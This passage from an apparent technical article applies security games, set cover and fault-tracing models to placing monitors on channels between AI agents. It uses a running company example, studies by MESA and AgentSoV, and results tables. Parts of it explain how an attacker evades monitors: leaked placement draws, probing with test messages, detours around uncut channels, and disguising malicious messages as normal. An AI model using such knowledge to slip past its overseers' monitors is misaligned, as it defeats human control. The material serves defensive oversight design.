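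These results come from a small table of 15 pairs of channels against five routes. On larger graphs, the numbers of rows and columns grow exponentially. *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* (Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a graph with 20 nodes that are all connected to one another. There are about two billion ways to place five checkpoints on its 190 edges and about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ paths without loops, counting every pair of nodes as a possible start and end, so the table would be too large for any computer to store.

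### The double-oracle method

Most of those placements and paths play no part in the solution, and the double-oracle method avoids listing them. An oracle here is a procedure that finds one side's best response to given odds. The method has five steps:

1. Start with a few placements and a few routes.
2. Solve the small game in which each side may use only the options listed so far. This is an ordinary linear program, and it gives odds for both sides.
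3. Search all possible placements for the best one against the attacker's current odds, and add it to the list.
4. Search all possible routes for the best one against the defender's current odds, and add that too.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until neither search finds an improvement.

For the company with two monitors, the method could start with the placement P→K and C→K and the route W→C→K:

| Round | Detection in the small game | What the searches add |
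|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | The placement W→C and C→K, which catches 0.80 on this route |
| 2 | 0.80 | The route M→P→K, which that placement leaves open |
| 3 | 0.65 | The route W→P→C→K, where detection is only 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.60 | The placement P→C and C→K, which catches 0.80 on the new route |
| 5 | 0.63 | Nothing, so the method stops |

The final odds are 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, as given above, and the method needed only three of the 15 placements and three of the five routes.

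When the method stops, each side's odds are a best response to the other's among all possible options, so they form an equilibrium of the full game. It always stops eventually, because in the worst case it lists every option. The operator can also stop early. The best placement found in step 3 gives an upper limit on what any odds could guarantee, and the best route found in step 4 gives what the current odds guarantee. In one of Jain and colleagues' tests, the gap between these two values fell to within 1% of the largest possible loss after about 210 rounds, while the exact solution took 310.

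The searches take the most time, and Jain and colleagues prove that both are NP-hard, even with a single entry point and a single target. Finding the best placement is as hard as covering a set with as few subsets as possible, because each monitor blocks an overlapping group of routes. The team tested the method on road maps of southern Mumbai, with entry points along the coast and targets inspired by the 2008 attacks on the city. On a map with 252 junctions, the computation took 17 seconds for one checkpoint and nine and a half hours for four. They concluded that the method needed more work before the police could use it. *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games* reports that later solvers have handled networks with tens of thousands of edges, but can take days or more when the inputs vary.

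Most agent systems are much smaller than cities, so in many of them a computer can do step 3 by trying every placement. This is harder with twenty agents that all talk to one another, a case closer to Jain and colleagues' example.

### Adding up the odds

Tsai and colleagues developed a much faster method that ignores complete placements and computes only the probability x of watching each channel. The program has the same form as the one for fixed monitors, but each node's number is now the chance of catching the attacker before that node. The variables can be fractions, so a computer can solve the program quickly. The method took less than a second on a simplified map of the Seoul subway with 46 stations. Unlike the minimum-cut method, it can handle targets of different value.

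The method assumes that the chances of detection along a route add up. This is correct with one checkpoint, because it can't be in two places in the same run. With two or more, the sum double-counts attacks that pass more than one checkpoint.

Tsai and colleagues show this with a small graph. Three parallel edges lead from the entry to a target worth 1, and a single edge leads from there to a target worth 2. The defender has two checkpoints, which catch every attacker who passes them. The linear program assigns a checkpoint to each parallel edge with probability 0.6 and to the last edge with probability 0.2. It adds these to get a 0.8 chance of catching an attacker who goes for the second target, for an expected loss of 0.4. But whenever one checkpoint is on the last edge, the other is on a parallel edge, and a third of the time that is the edge the attacker used, so the sum counts the same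 catch twice. The true chance of catching the attacker is 0.73, and the expected loss is 0.53. The best possible placement probabilities give a loss of 0.44. Jain and colleagues state that the linear program's probabilities give a loss of at least 0.8 here, but this is too high, since choosing evenly among the parallel edges gives 0.53.

Jain and colleagues are right, however, that the error has no upper limit. If the second target is worth 100 instead of 2, a defender using the shortcut's odds loses about 17. The defender would lose only 0.67 by always watching the last edge and one of the three parallel edges, chosen at random.

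Tsai and colleagues prove a guarantee for a defender who draws each checkpoint separately using the computed odds. With two checkpoints, she saves at least 75% as much value as the best strategy would, and with any number she saves at least 63% as much. Because the guarantee covers only the value saved, it still allows large avoidable losses. In the example with a target worth 100, a defender who loses 17 saves 84 of the 101 units at stake, but loses at least 25 times as much as necessary. For an operator protecting a deployment key, the loss matters more than the value saved.

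Test results also differ on how often the problem arises. On 1,000 random graphs with at most 20 edges, Tsai and colleagues found that the shortcut gave the same strategy as an exact solver 84% of the time. On Mumbai maps with 45 junctions and two checkpoints, Jain and colleagues found that it was suboptimal in 90% of trials. Its average error was 215, with targets worth 500 on average. The Mumbai result is probably the better indication of the risk, because some of the random graphs had enough checkpoints to make placement trivial.

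The error is small in the company's system. When adapted to imperfect monitors, the shortcut gives an estimated detection probability of 0.665 with two monitors. The odds it produces guarantee 0.626, just below the optimal 0.63. An operator can safely use the shortcut to generate candidate odds, as long as somebody then computes the true detection probability on the worst route.

### Checking each message separately

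A police force has a fixed number of officers, but a company that runs a language model as a monitor usually has a limit on its average bill. It can therefore use a different number of monitors in each run, deciding separately for each message whether to check it, with a different probability on each channel.

Vaněk, Yin and colleagues study this arrangement in *Game-theoretic Resource Allocation for Malicious Packet Detection in Computer Networks* (2012). Each firewall or proxy server in their model inspects a chosen fraction of the packets that pass through it. Inspection slows the network, so the budget limits the total number of inspected packets, and inspecting the same fraction uses more of the budget at a busy point than at a quiet one. The attacker knows the fractions. Because the points inspect independently, the chance of passing along a route unseen is again the product of the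 chances of passing each point unseen, and the logarithms used for fixed monitors work here too.

In one example, three points carry 5, 3 and 5 units of traffic, and the budget is enough to inspect 6 units. The best plan is to inspect 86% of the traffic at the point with 3 units, 69% at one of the points with 5 units, and none at the other. A detected attacker also loses the computer used for the attack, which counts as a penalty of 1. Under this plan, the attacker's expected gain from striking the more valuable target, worth 6, is almost zero after including the penalty.

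If the software company independently checks C→K every time, P→K with probability 0.7, and W→C and P→C with probability 0.15 each, it still guarantees a detection probability of 0.63 and uses two monitors on average, though a given run may use from one to four. In other systems, a coordinated draw can be better because it avoids putting two monitors on the same route while leaving another unmonitored. Vaněk and colleagues assume perfect detectors, so an operator would have to multiply each inspection rate by the monitor's detection probability.

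Separate checks also let the system make the random choice when a message arrives, so there is no schedule for an attacker to find.

### Visible placements and visible odds

Lin and colleagues compare three games on the same graph to study how much an attacker's knowledge matters. In the first, both sides choose at the same time. In the second, the attacker sees the placement before choosing a route. In the third, the attacker knows the probability of each placement but not which one was drawn.

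When the attacker and defender choose at the same time, there may be no stable pair of fixed choices, because the attacker prefers an unwatched route and the defender then prefers to watch it. If both can randomise, a stable pair always exists.

The defender always has a best placement when the attacker can see where the monitors are, although it can be hard to find. If the attacker sees only the probability of each placement, the defender has a best set of probabilities as long as the attacker breaks ties in her favour. If the attacker breaks ties against her, she may have no best set, because she can keep getting closer to a payoff without ever reaching it, as in Conitzer's game.

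Hiding the randomly chosen placement makes the computation harder for both sides. An attacker who can see the placement can find the best route with an ordinary shortest-path calculation. Lin and colleagues prove that finding the best route is NP-hard when the attacker knows only the odds of each placement, and that finding the defender's best odds is also NP-hard.

They explain the difference with a graph that has two stages, each with a left and a right channel. Perfect sensors watch both left channels in half of the runs and both right channels in the other half. Although each channel is watched exactly half the time, an attacker who stays on one side gets through half the time, while one who switches sides is always caught.

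No set of fixed channel lengths can represent this. Both left channels would need a positive chance of passage for the left–left route to have a chance of ½, and both right channels would need the same for the right–right route. Multiplying the chances for the first left channel and the second right channel would then give the left–right route a positive chance of passage, but its true chance is zero. The shortest-path method fails because the sensors' positions depend on one another.

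The best attack route against a random placement is often a compromise that is not the best against any single placement in the draw. An operator who tests only the best attack on each placement can therefore miss it. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, those attacks included a best attack on the random placement in only 54% of 3,000 cases. Adding up to eight routes per target that were short on average across the draw raised the success rate to 99% of 1,000 cases.

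The method for random placements resembles the double-oracle method but uses fast approximate searches instead of exact ones. The table compares the results of this method and the method for visible placements with those of full enumeration. Differences are percentages of the range of the defender's possible payoffs.

| Game | Average difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker sees the placement | 3.64% | 48.36% |
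| Both choose at once | 0.466% | 15.69% |
| Attacker sees the odds | 0.433% | 4.34% |

The three averages measure different things, so they don't show that the random games are easier to solve. The 3.64% is a true distance from the best placement. The other two averages compare payoffs from two computed solutions, and a solution that overlooks some of the attacker's routes can look better than it is. A game in which both sides choose at once may also have several equilibria with different payoffs. The exact comparisons cover graphs with at most eight nodes, so they provide little evidence about a system with 20 agents. Adding monitors one at a time had an average gap of 43% against an attacker who saw the placement, which still supports the earlier warning about that approach.

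### What must stay secret

The defender can let the attacker know the graph, the quality of each monitor and the odds, because the figures of 0.36 and 0.63 already assume that the attacker knows all of these and picks the best route.

The draw for the current run has to stay secret. If the attacker sees it before choosing a route, the defender's detection rate is an average over visible placements, which can't be better than the rate for the best fixed placement and can be much worse. With two monitors, the company's draw puts them on P→K and C→K in 70% of runs. An attacker who sees this goes through C→K, where the company catches 60% of attacks. In the other 30% of runs, the attacker sees that P→K is open and always gets through. Average detection is then 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, below the 0.60 that the fixed pair guarantees.

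With two monitors, randomising improves detection by three percentage points over the fixed pair if the draw never leaks. Each percentage point of runs in which the draw leaks lowers detection by 0.21 percentage points, so the fixed pair is the safer choice if the draw leaks in more than one run in seven. With three monitors, random placement has a larger advantage, and the draw could leak in up to half of the runs before fixed placement was better. With one monitor, the company has nothing to lose by randomising, because a single visible monitor guarantees no detection.

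In an agent system, the draw could leak through a configuration file that agents can read, or through the extra delay on a monitored channel. The company could prevent the second leak by adding a similar delay to channels without a monitor, though this would slow honest work. It should also make a new draw for each run. If it kept the same one for a week, an attacker could locate the monitors with test messages, just as with a fixed placement. The company can safely publish old draws if each new draw is independent of them.

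### Intruders who are already inside

The value of secrecy also depends on the shape of the network. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) models an intruder who has already entered and moves quietly toward a target between the defender's visits. The defender doesn't know where the intruder is, so the model gives every possible starting point equal weight. The defender protects a few nodes, and a protected node always catches an intruder who passes through it.

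The defender returns at random times. In the experiments, the intruder takes an average of two steps between visits. The chance of completing at least n steps before the next visit is (2/3)ⁿ, which is 44% for two steps and 13% for five. Long routes are therefore risky for the intruder even without sensors.

Kouam and Rass compare an intruder who knows exactly which nodes are protected, one who knows nothing and considers every placement equally likely, and one with partial and possibly wrong beliefs. They compute the best placement against each intruder on three attack graphs.

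The largest graph, with 33 nodes and 57 edges, came from Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable web application. Its four main lines of attack are largely independent, and no single node lies on all of them. The best placement of five protected nodes left the intruder a 0.09 chance of success. A simple rule that protects nodes along the shortest path left a 0.275 chance, because the intruder could switch to a parallel route. Much of the gain came from protecting nodes that several attacks share, such as a database that two of them pass through. The best placement also depended on what the intruder knew.

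On a 16-node graph of a mobile industrial robot, secrecy made no difference to the best placement or the intruder's chance of success. Both were the same in all three cases because most starting points had only one sensible route to a target. Similarly, an operator whose agents all reach their tools through one gateway may gain more from improving the monitor there than from hiding it.

These results are limited evidence about random placement. Kouam and Rass consider only fixed placements, arguing that randomised responses are often difficult to implement in practice, and they assume perfect sensors. Their shortest-path rule is also a weak baseline, so the threefold improvement doesn't show how much optimisation would gain over a sensible manual placement.

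An example from Kouam and Rass shows what random placement could add. An intruder can take either of two short routes, each with a 0.80 chance of success, or a long one with a 0.35 chance, and the defender can protect one node. If the intruder sees a fixed placement, the chance of success stays at 0.80. Kouam and Rass suggest planting misleading clues so that the intruder picks the protected route, which works only as long as the intruder believes them. If the defender tosses a coin before each round to decide which short route to protect, the intruder's best chance falls to 0.40, even if the intruder knows about the coin toss. Random placement may be awkward for a security team that has to reconfigure servers by hand, but software that assigns monitors to AI agents can do it with a random number.

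## Monitors that watch several agents, and faults nobody intended

A monitor on a channel reads one stream of messages, but many real monitors see more than that. A log collector on a shared memory reads everything that several agents write there, and one reviewer may look after a whole team. Suppose the software company has added a support agent, which answers customers, and a tester, which runs new code. It now has six agents and can choose from three monitors:

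| Monitor | Agents it sees |
|---|---|
| Log collector | Mail reader, support agent, planner, coding agent |
| Front-office review | Web reader, mail reader, support agent |
| Engineering review | Planner, coding agent, tester |

For now, assume that a monitor catches every misuse of an agent it sees.

### Covering as many agents as possible

A set cover is a group of monitors that together see every agent. The two reviews here form a minimum set cover, because together they see all six agents and no single monitor does. If the budget is too small for a set cover, the company can aim for maximum coverage, which means seeing as many agents as the budget allows, perhaps with more weight on the important ones. Both problems are NP-hard, but *Network Inspection Using Heterogeneous Sensors for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (2023) notes that modern optimisation software can find exact minimum set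 covers even in large networks.

A simpler method is to add monitors one at a time, each time choosing the one that covers the most agents not already covered. The company would start with the log collector, which covers four agents. Adding either review would bring the total to five, whereas the two reviews together cover all six.

Adding monitors one at a time did badly against an attacker who picks the weakest route. For coverage, there is a limit to how badly it can do, because coverage is submodular, which means that it has diminishing returns. A new monitor adds at least as much to a small group of monitors as to a larger group that contains the small one. The engineering review sees three agents by itself but adds only one after the log collector. If f(A) is the number of agents that a group A sees, and m is a new monitor, the condition is:

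*f(A plus m) − f(A) ≥ f(B plus m) − f(B), whenever B contains A.*

Suppose the best k monitors cover N agents, and the method has covered n so far. Adding all k of those monitors to the ones already in place would bring the total to at least N, a gain of at least N − n. By diminishing returns, at least one of them would add at least (N − n)/k on its own. The method picks the monitor that adds most, so each pick closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, N − n. After k picks, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of N. This is 25% for two monitors and rises towards 1/e, or about 37%, as k grows. The method therefore always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best coverage. *Robust Submodular Maximization* (2017) credits this result to a 1978 paper by Nemhauser and colleagues.

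The guarantee fails when the objective is a worst case. If two routes share no channel and only the less protected one counts, the first monitor adds nothing, but a second one on the other route adds a lot. Returns then increase instead of diminishing, and a single pick may not close any of the gap to the best result. *Robust Subset Selection by Greedy and Evolutionary Pareto Optimization* (2022) cites a proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of the best result when maximising the worst of several submodular objectives. The simple method can still work well in practice. In the same paper's experiments on spreading influence through a network, it was competitive with a well-known specialised algorithm and took less time.

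A similar problem arises if an attacker can disable a monitor. *Robust Monotone Submodular Function Maximization* (2015) gives an example that can be adapted to agents. Suppose a company with ten agents can buy ten monitors. One candidate sees all ten agents, ten others see one agent each, and the rest see nothing useful. The one-at-a-time method buys the wide monitor first. No other monitor then adds coverage, so the method may spend the rest of the budget on useless ones. If it does, an attacker who disables the wide monitor leaves the company with no coverage. With the ten narrow monitors, the company would still see nine agents after losing any one monitor.

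Randomising can restore the 63% guarantee. Milošević, Dahan and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Monitoring of Networked Systems with Heterogeneous Security Levels*, describe a method that works like this:

1. Give every agent the same weight.
2. Add monitors one at a time to cover as much weight as possible.
3. Raise the weight of the agents left unwatched relative to the others.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and keep every placement found along the way.
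5. In live use, draw one of those placements at random for each run.

In step 2 the weights are fixed, so the objective is ordinary weighted coverage and the guarantee applies. Raising the weights of neglected agents then spreads protection across the agents. The worst-protected agent gets at least 63% of the protection that the best possible odds would give it, minus an error that shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

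### Inspection games with overlapping views

In a network inspection game, a defender places a few sensors that each monitor a set of components, and an attacker chooses which components to strike. *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (2017) began a series of papers on these games by Mathieu Dahan and colleagues. The paper pairs the set cover with a set packing, which is a group of components chosen so that no sensor monitors more than one of them. The web reader and the tester form a set packing in the company's system, and no larger one exists.

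Suppose the minimum set cover has n monitors, the maximum set packing has m agents, and the company can run b monitors at a time. By rotating the b monitors evenly over the set cover, the company can watch every agent at least b/n of the time. An attacker who strikes a random member of the set packing meets a monitor at most b/m of the time. If n equals m, neither side can do better. In the company's system both are 2, so with one monitor the best detection probability is a half, which the company can achieve by choosing between the two reviews at random with equal probability.

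All agents count equally in this calculation. Suppose instead that misusing the coding agent would cause 10 units of harm, the planner 8, the mail reader 5, the support agent 4, the tester 3 and the web reader 1. The company can still run only one monitor at a time.

| Rule | Largest expected loss | What the attacker strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate evenly between the reviews | 5 | Coding agent |
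| Always run the log collector | 3 | Tester |
| Log collector 62.5% of the time, engineering review 37.5% | 1.875 | Mail reader or tester |

No other odds can guarantee an expected loss below 1.875, because an attacker who strikes the mail reader with probability 0.375 and the tester with probability 0.625 causes that loss whichever monitor is running.

The best odds leave the web reader unwatched. Milošević, Dahan and colleagues (2019) prove in *A Network Monitoring Game with Heterogeneous Component Criticality Levels* that leaving a component unwatched can be optimal when there is only one sensor or when the sensors' views don't overlap. This is because, as with the wiki among the three permissions, the attacker can already expect to cause at least as much loss elsewhere. When views don't overlap, each view can be treated as a single target whose loss is that of its most critical component,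 so levelling the expected losses gives the best odds here too.

The attacker in these games strikes a component directly and doesn't travel through the network, so an operator who uses this result has to count any harm that the web reader's messages can cause downstream as part of the web reader's loss. If the company counted only what the web reader can do by itself, it would leave one of its two entry points unwatched.

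Rotating over a set cover can be far from optimal when components differ widely in importance. Milošević and colleagues tested this on a model of a water network with 1,332 possible sensor sites and 150 sensors. The rotation allowed about twice the optimal loss. They improved the rotation by repeatedly adding the best new placement, which is the defender's half of the double-oracle method. After 391 seconds, the loss was within 11% of the optimum.

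The 2023 paper offers a faster approximation. It treats each sensor as if it protected only the most vulnerable component in its view, so a single integer program can choose both the locations and the odds. On a Kentucky water network with 496 pipes, the resulting plans were on average 3.6% from optimal and used at most 20 locations, while the optimal plans used up to 180. An operator of AI agents would have to build and maintain another connection for each extra location, so the simpler plan may be worth the small loss in protection. However, Milošević and colleagues assigned the pipes' security levels at random, and the gap from optimal could differ in a system where the important components are close together.

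In *Security Allocation in Networked Control Systems under Stealthy Attacks*, Nguyen, Teixeira and Medvedev (2023) derive a condition for placing fixed monitors that the attacker can see. In their model, a disturbance at one node spreads through the network to a distant target that the defender doesn't know. The monitors must therefore form a dominating set, meaning that every node either has a monitor or is next to one. This is a set cover in which each monitor covers its own node and the neighbouring nodes.

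### Imperfect views

*Strategic Network Inspection with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities* (Bahamondes and Dahan, 2024) models sensors that can miss attacks and an attacker who can strike several components at once. When several monitors watch the same component, the model multiplies their chances of missing an attack, as for monitors along a route. If the log collector and the front-office review each catch half of the attacks on the agents they watch, an attack on the mail reader, which both watch, goes undetected a quarter of the time, and one on the web reader, which only one of them watches, goes undetected half the time.

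When monitors' views overlap, finding the best placement is NP-hard, even if the attacker's odds are known and no component is visible from more than two locations. For views that don't overlap, Bahamondes and Dahan had already found formulas for the best odds. *Network Inspection Using Heterogeneous Sensors for Detecting Strategic Attacks* makes use of this simpler case by assigning each component to just one member of a minimum set cover.

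The 63% guarantee is also less reassuring when the defender counts missed attacks instead of caught ones. If the best placement catches 99 attacks out of 100, a method that guarantees 63% of this could miss 37 attacks instead of one. Bahamondes and Dahan therefore also consider the reverse method, which starts with monitors everywhere and removes the least useful one at each step. They show that the number of missed attacks is at most this many times the minimum:

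*1 / (1 − p)ᵈ*

In this factor, p is the highest detection probability of any monitor, and d is the largest number of locations from which any one component can be monitored. With p = 0.5 and d = 2, the factor is 4. With p = 0.9 and d = 3, it is 1,000, so the guarantee is weakest for systems with the best monitors. The results may be much better than the guarantee, but an operator with good monitors should check the results by computing the misses directly.

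### Fixed cameras that turn at random

Some monitors are hard to move but easy to redirect. *A Unified Framework for Joint Sensor Placement and Scheduling for Intrusion Detection* (Bhargav, Ghasemi and Sundaram, 2026) studies cameras that stay in one place but can face four directions. The defender chooses the locations once and then randomises the directions, while an intruder picks a path past the cameras. A company could similarly install log collectors permanently and randomise which logs its reviewing model reads.

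The value of a set of locations is the value of the game played with the cameras there. Bhargav and colleagues prove that this value is weakly submodular. A camera may add more to a large group than to a small one, but only by a limited amount, ε. If V is the value of the best B locations, adding cameras one at a time achieves at least:

*½ × (V − (B − 1) × ε)*

With identical cameras, the factor of ½ improves to 63%. But this guarantee is useful only if ε is small, and the upper limit that Bhargav and colleagues prove for ε is at least twice V. With that limit, the formula gives a negative number for any budget of two or more cameras, so it guarantees nothing. They call the limit conservative, and their estimates of ε from simulations were much smaller.

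The simulations are better evidence for the method. On a grid of nine rooms with 14 possible locations and 50 intruder paths, Bhargav and colleagues compared one-at-a-time placement with an exhaustive search for budgets of one to five cameras. One-at-a-time placement achieved 92% of the best value on average and found the best placement in more than half the cases.

Their measure of value overrates random schedules, however, because it averages the logarithm of the chance of a miss rather than taking the logarithm of the average chance. Suppose a camera faces the intruder's path half the time, missing 1% of intruders when it does and all of them when it doesn't. Averaging the logarithms gives a 10% chance of a miss, but the true chance is 50.5%. An operator who borrows the method should calculate the true chance before relying on the result.

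### When the opponent is chance

Honest mistakes aren't aimed at gaps in monitoring, so the company can minimise the average loss instead of the worst one. To do this, it can weight each agent by how often it errs and how much harm its errors do. Weighted coverage is submodular, so the 63% guarantee applies again.

Randomising no longer helps, because the average over several placements can't be better than the best of them. Suppose all six agents are equally likely to err, and their errors do as much damage as deliberate misuse would. If the company always runs the log collector, the average loss from a fault is 0.67 units. If it randomises with the odds that were best against an attacker, the average rises to 1.04. In return, those odds reduce the largest expected loss an attacker can cause from 3 to 1.875. An operator who worries about both faults and attacks has to decide how much protection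 against one to give up for the other.

After a fault, the operator also wants to know where it began. An early mistake can pass through several agents before anyone notices, and the agent that produces the wrong answer may have done its own job correctly. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSoV*, adapt a method from factories, where engineers trace a defect in a finished product back to the machine that caused it. The method divides a run into stages, such as finding information, reasoning about it and writing the answer, and models how errors spread from one stage to the next:

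*xₖ = Fₖxₖ₋₁ + Bₖuₖ + Hₖzₖ + wₖ*

*yₖ = Cₖxₖ + vₖ*

This is a state-space model, which tracks a hidden state over time from partial measurements. The hidden state x describes the work at stage k, including any errors in it. The input u is what the stage receives, z is a fault that begins there, and y is what a monitor can measure, such as the number of failed tool calls or a numerical summary of the text. The terms w and v are random noise. The matrix F determines how much of the previous state carries over, B how the input affects the current state, H how a new fault enters the state, and C which parts of the state a monitor can measure.

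Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a web-browsing agent that retrieves a wrong fact. The fault first appears as an error of 1 in retrieval, 0.3 in reasoning and 0.2 in verification. Multiplying by F gives errors of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.32 at the next stage. A fault that begins in the reasoning at that next stage instead produces an error of 1 in reasoning alone, with no error at the earlier stage. The two faults may lead to the same wrong answer, but they produce different patterns of error across the stages.

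An operator fits the model to fault-free runs, then compares a failed run with the model's predictions. The software searches for the smallest set of faults that explains the differences across the whole run. A stage with a large error may not be the source, because a fault at an earlier stage may better explain that error.

### Choosing stages that tell faults apart

AgentSoV chooses which stages to monitor by making this quantity as large as possible within the budget:

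*log det(sum of I over the monitored stages + η × identity matrix)*

For each stage, the matrix I measures how much the stage's output reveals about each possible fault, compared with normal variation. The determinant, det, is large when the outputs together reveal every fault separately, and small when some faults look alike. The small number η keeps the logarithm defined when the determinant would otherwise be zero.

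Suppose a fault in retrieval and a fault in reasoning would affect the final answer equally. A monitor on the final answer can't distinguish them, and adding a second monitor that measures the same effect doesn't help. Leaving out η, the determinant for those two monitors is 2 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 0. With one monitor on the final answer and another on the retrieved information, it is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, so the rule ranks this pair higher.

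Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSoV on recorded runs from three sources. The BFCL runs involve a single agent that calls tools, the Magentic-One runs involve an orchestrator that directs specialist agents, and the AEGIS runs involve five agents and contain faults that researchers inserted. The table compares AgentSoV with guessing and with the best of three ways of prompting the language model GPT-5.5.

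| Task | Random guess | GPT-5.5 | AgentSoV |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL: find the exact faulty step | 11.7% | 16.5% | 37.5% |
| Magentic-One: find the exact faulty step | 13.6% | 31.5% | 39.3% |
| AEGIS: find exactly which agents were faulty | 9.0% | 16.5% | 46.8% |

Leaving out the model of how errors spread lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points on BFCL and three on Magentic-One, but hardly changed it on AEGIS.

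On Magentic-One, AgentSoV was as accurate with 10% of the stages monitored as with all of them, but on BFCL it needed broader coverage. The Magentic-One result suggests that an operator could save most of the cost of monitoring, but the smaller set of monitors only matched a fairly low accuracy. Even with every stage monitored, AgentSoV named the wrong step about six times in ten. The test also had just 54 failed runs, so one changed answer moves the accuracy by almost two percentage points.

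Some monitors made the results worse. Hiding the outputs of two of the five AEGIS agents improved AgentSoV's accuracy, apparently because those outputs obscured the signs of faults elsewhere. But in Magentic-One, hiding the web-browsing agent's outputs caused the largest drop in accuracy. In a coverage model, an extra monitor never makes the results worse, but a fitted model can become less accurate when it receives more data. An operator should therefore test each candidate monitor on past failures with known causes before deploying it.

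### Catching an attacker or locating a fault

The best place for a monitor to catch an attacker can differ from the best place to locate a fault, even in a very small system. Suppose a web reader W and a mail reader M both report to a planner P, which uses the deployment key K. The channels are W→P, M→P and P→K. The company can afford one perfect monitor, which flags anything wrong that passes it.

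An attacker who can see the monitor may enter through either reader, so only a monitor on P→K stops every attack. Suppose instead that the company knows a run has failed because exactly one of the three agents made a mistake, with each equally likely to be responsible. Every mistake passes along P→K, so an alarm there doesn't help identify which agent made it. If the monitor is on W→P, an alarm identifies the web reader. If there is no alarm, the mistake came from the mail reader or the planner, and the company can guess between them.

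| Monitor | Attacks stopped | Faults traced to the right agent |
|---|---|---|
| W→P | None | 2 in 3 |
| M→P | None | 2 in 3 |
| P→K | All | 1 in 3 |

AgentSoV's rule doesn't directly optimize the last column. If each mistake keeps its full strength as it travels and all measurements are equally noisy, the determinant is largest for P→K, because all three faults are visible there. With two monitors, the rule would choose P→K and one of the readers' channels, a pair that still traces only two faults in three. Monitors on W→P and M→P would trace all of them, because if neither raises an alarm, the planner must be at fault. The determinant measures how accurately the size of each fault can be estimated, and it doesn't use the fact that exactly one agent failed.

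A monitor meant to stop an attack has to raise the alarm before the planner uses the key, so the company must pay for a check on every message. To locate a fault, the company can store messages cheaply and analyse them only after something goes wrong. It could therefore keep its live monitor on P→K and only record the messages on W→P and M→P. Those records would be less reliable after an attack, because AgentSoV looks for departures from normal output, and an attacker can try to make malicious messages look normal.

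## Placement tested on language-model agents

The placement methods so far take the graph, the detection probabilities and the attacker's options as given. Li and colleagues instead ran real agent systems, measured how much damage an attack on each channel did, and tested how much of it a few monitors could prevent. Their tool, MESA, scores every channel, and the operator monitors channels in order of score, highest first, until the budget runs out.

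### How MESA ranks channels

Six of the eight quantities in the score come from the graph alone. Three of them raise a channel's score:

- its betweenness, which counts how many of the shortest paths between pairs of agents use it
- its bottleneck value, which is 1 if no detour connects its two ends, and otherwise 1 minus 1 divided by the length of the shortest detour
- a bridge indicator, which is 1 if there is no detour and 0 otherwise

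The other three, which lower it, are the number of channels leaving the sender, the number entering the receiver, and the larger of the two agents' total channel counts. Li and colleagues reason that well-connected agents have more chances to compare messages and notice a false one.

The last two quantities come from test runs without any attack. In the first test, the operator removes the channel and measures how far accuracy drops. In the second, the operator keeps the channel but replaces its messages with filler that suits the sender's role and contains no information. A large drop in either test raises the score.

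To combine the eight, MESA ranks a system's channels on each quantity, scales the ranks from 0 to 1, and reverses them for the three quantities that lower risk. The bridge indicator keeps its value of 0 or 1. The score is the plain average:

*score = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₈) / 8*

Li and colleagues also tried fitting the weights to data on successful attacks, but the fitted weights did slightly worse than equal weights on topologies left out of the fitting. They had considered three more quantities and dropped them. One was meant to measure whether the receiver could find the same information elsewhere, but it mostly reflected how many other messages the receiver had.

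The software company's system shows how a ranking can differ from a good placement. On the six graph quantities, M→P scores highest (0.73) and C→K second (0.70), while P→K ties for last (0.33) because the planner can also reach the key through the coding agent. Monitors on the top two channels would miss the route W→P→K, whereas monitors on P→K and C→K would form a cut, covering every route to the key. The two tests on clean runs could change the order, but each channel is still scored separately, so a pair gets no credit for forming a cut.

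### Customer-service results

The test systems had five to seven agents in eight topologies: a chain, a ring, a hub with one central agent, a hierarchy, a hybrid, a mesh in which every agent talks to every other, and two kinds of random graph. The agents handled customer service (20 invented cases about refunds, exchanges and warranties), programming (50 short problems) or debate (75 questions in mathematics and common sense). Li and colleagues used five open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters, but ran the ranking tests on only the three smallest.

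Each attack again replaced the messages on one channel with plausible falsehoods. It succeeded if it turned a correct result into a wrong one. Li and colleagues ran the removal and filler tests on half of the tasks, judged the ranking by attacks on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

In customer service, the worst 20% of channels accounted for 59% of successful attacks. The table shows the share of successful attacks that entered through the chosen channels.

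| Channels chosen by | 10% of channels | 20% of channels |
|---|---|---|
| MESA | 33.9% | 42.9% |
| Graph quantities only | 16.9% | 24.9% |
| Chance | 15.5% | 22.0% |

A ranking based on the attack outcomes, which an operator wouldn't have in advance, covered 39.6% with 10% of channels. MESA therefore closed about three quarters of the gap between chance and that ranking. The graph quantities alone barely beat chance, so most of the gain came from the tests on clean runs.

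A random 10% of channels covers 15.5% of attacks because budgets round up to whole channels. In a chain with four channels, a 10% budget allows one monitored channel, which is a quarter of them. Across the five main topologies, the "10%" budget comes to about 16% of the channels on average. The headline figures come from choosing one or two channels out of four to 14.

The two clean tests also take many runs. A system with 28 channels and 20 test tasks needs 1,120, one for each combination of task, channel and test. An operator with a test copy of the system could instead corrupt each channel in turn, which would take half as many runs for each type of attack. MESA's advantage is that it doesn't require guessing what the attack will look like. A fair comparison would rank the channels by attacks on half of the tasks and judge that ranking on the other half. The hindsight ranking uses the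 same outcomes to choose the channels and to judge the choice, so it doesn't provide that comparison.

Li and colleagues also rebuilt the customer-service system in LangGraph, a widely used framework for agent systems. The original scores still predicted which channels were most damaging, with rank correlations of 0.71 and 0.86 for the two models tested (1 is perfect agreement).

### Placement limits and detector limits

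Monitoring a dangerous channel helps only if the monitor can detect an attack. Li and colleagues next installed a real detector, a language model that checks whether the claims in a message agree with the receiver's other evidence. When the detector flagged a message, the system replaced it with a placeholder and redid the rest of the run. The test covered two models and five topologies.

| Channels watched | Attacks prevented (95% interval) | Accuracy on harmless tasks | Detector calls |
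|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, by MESA | 32.2% (21–44%) | 93.3% | 3,105 |
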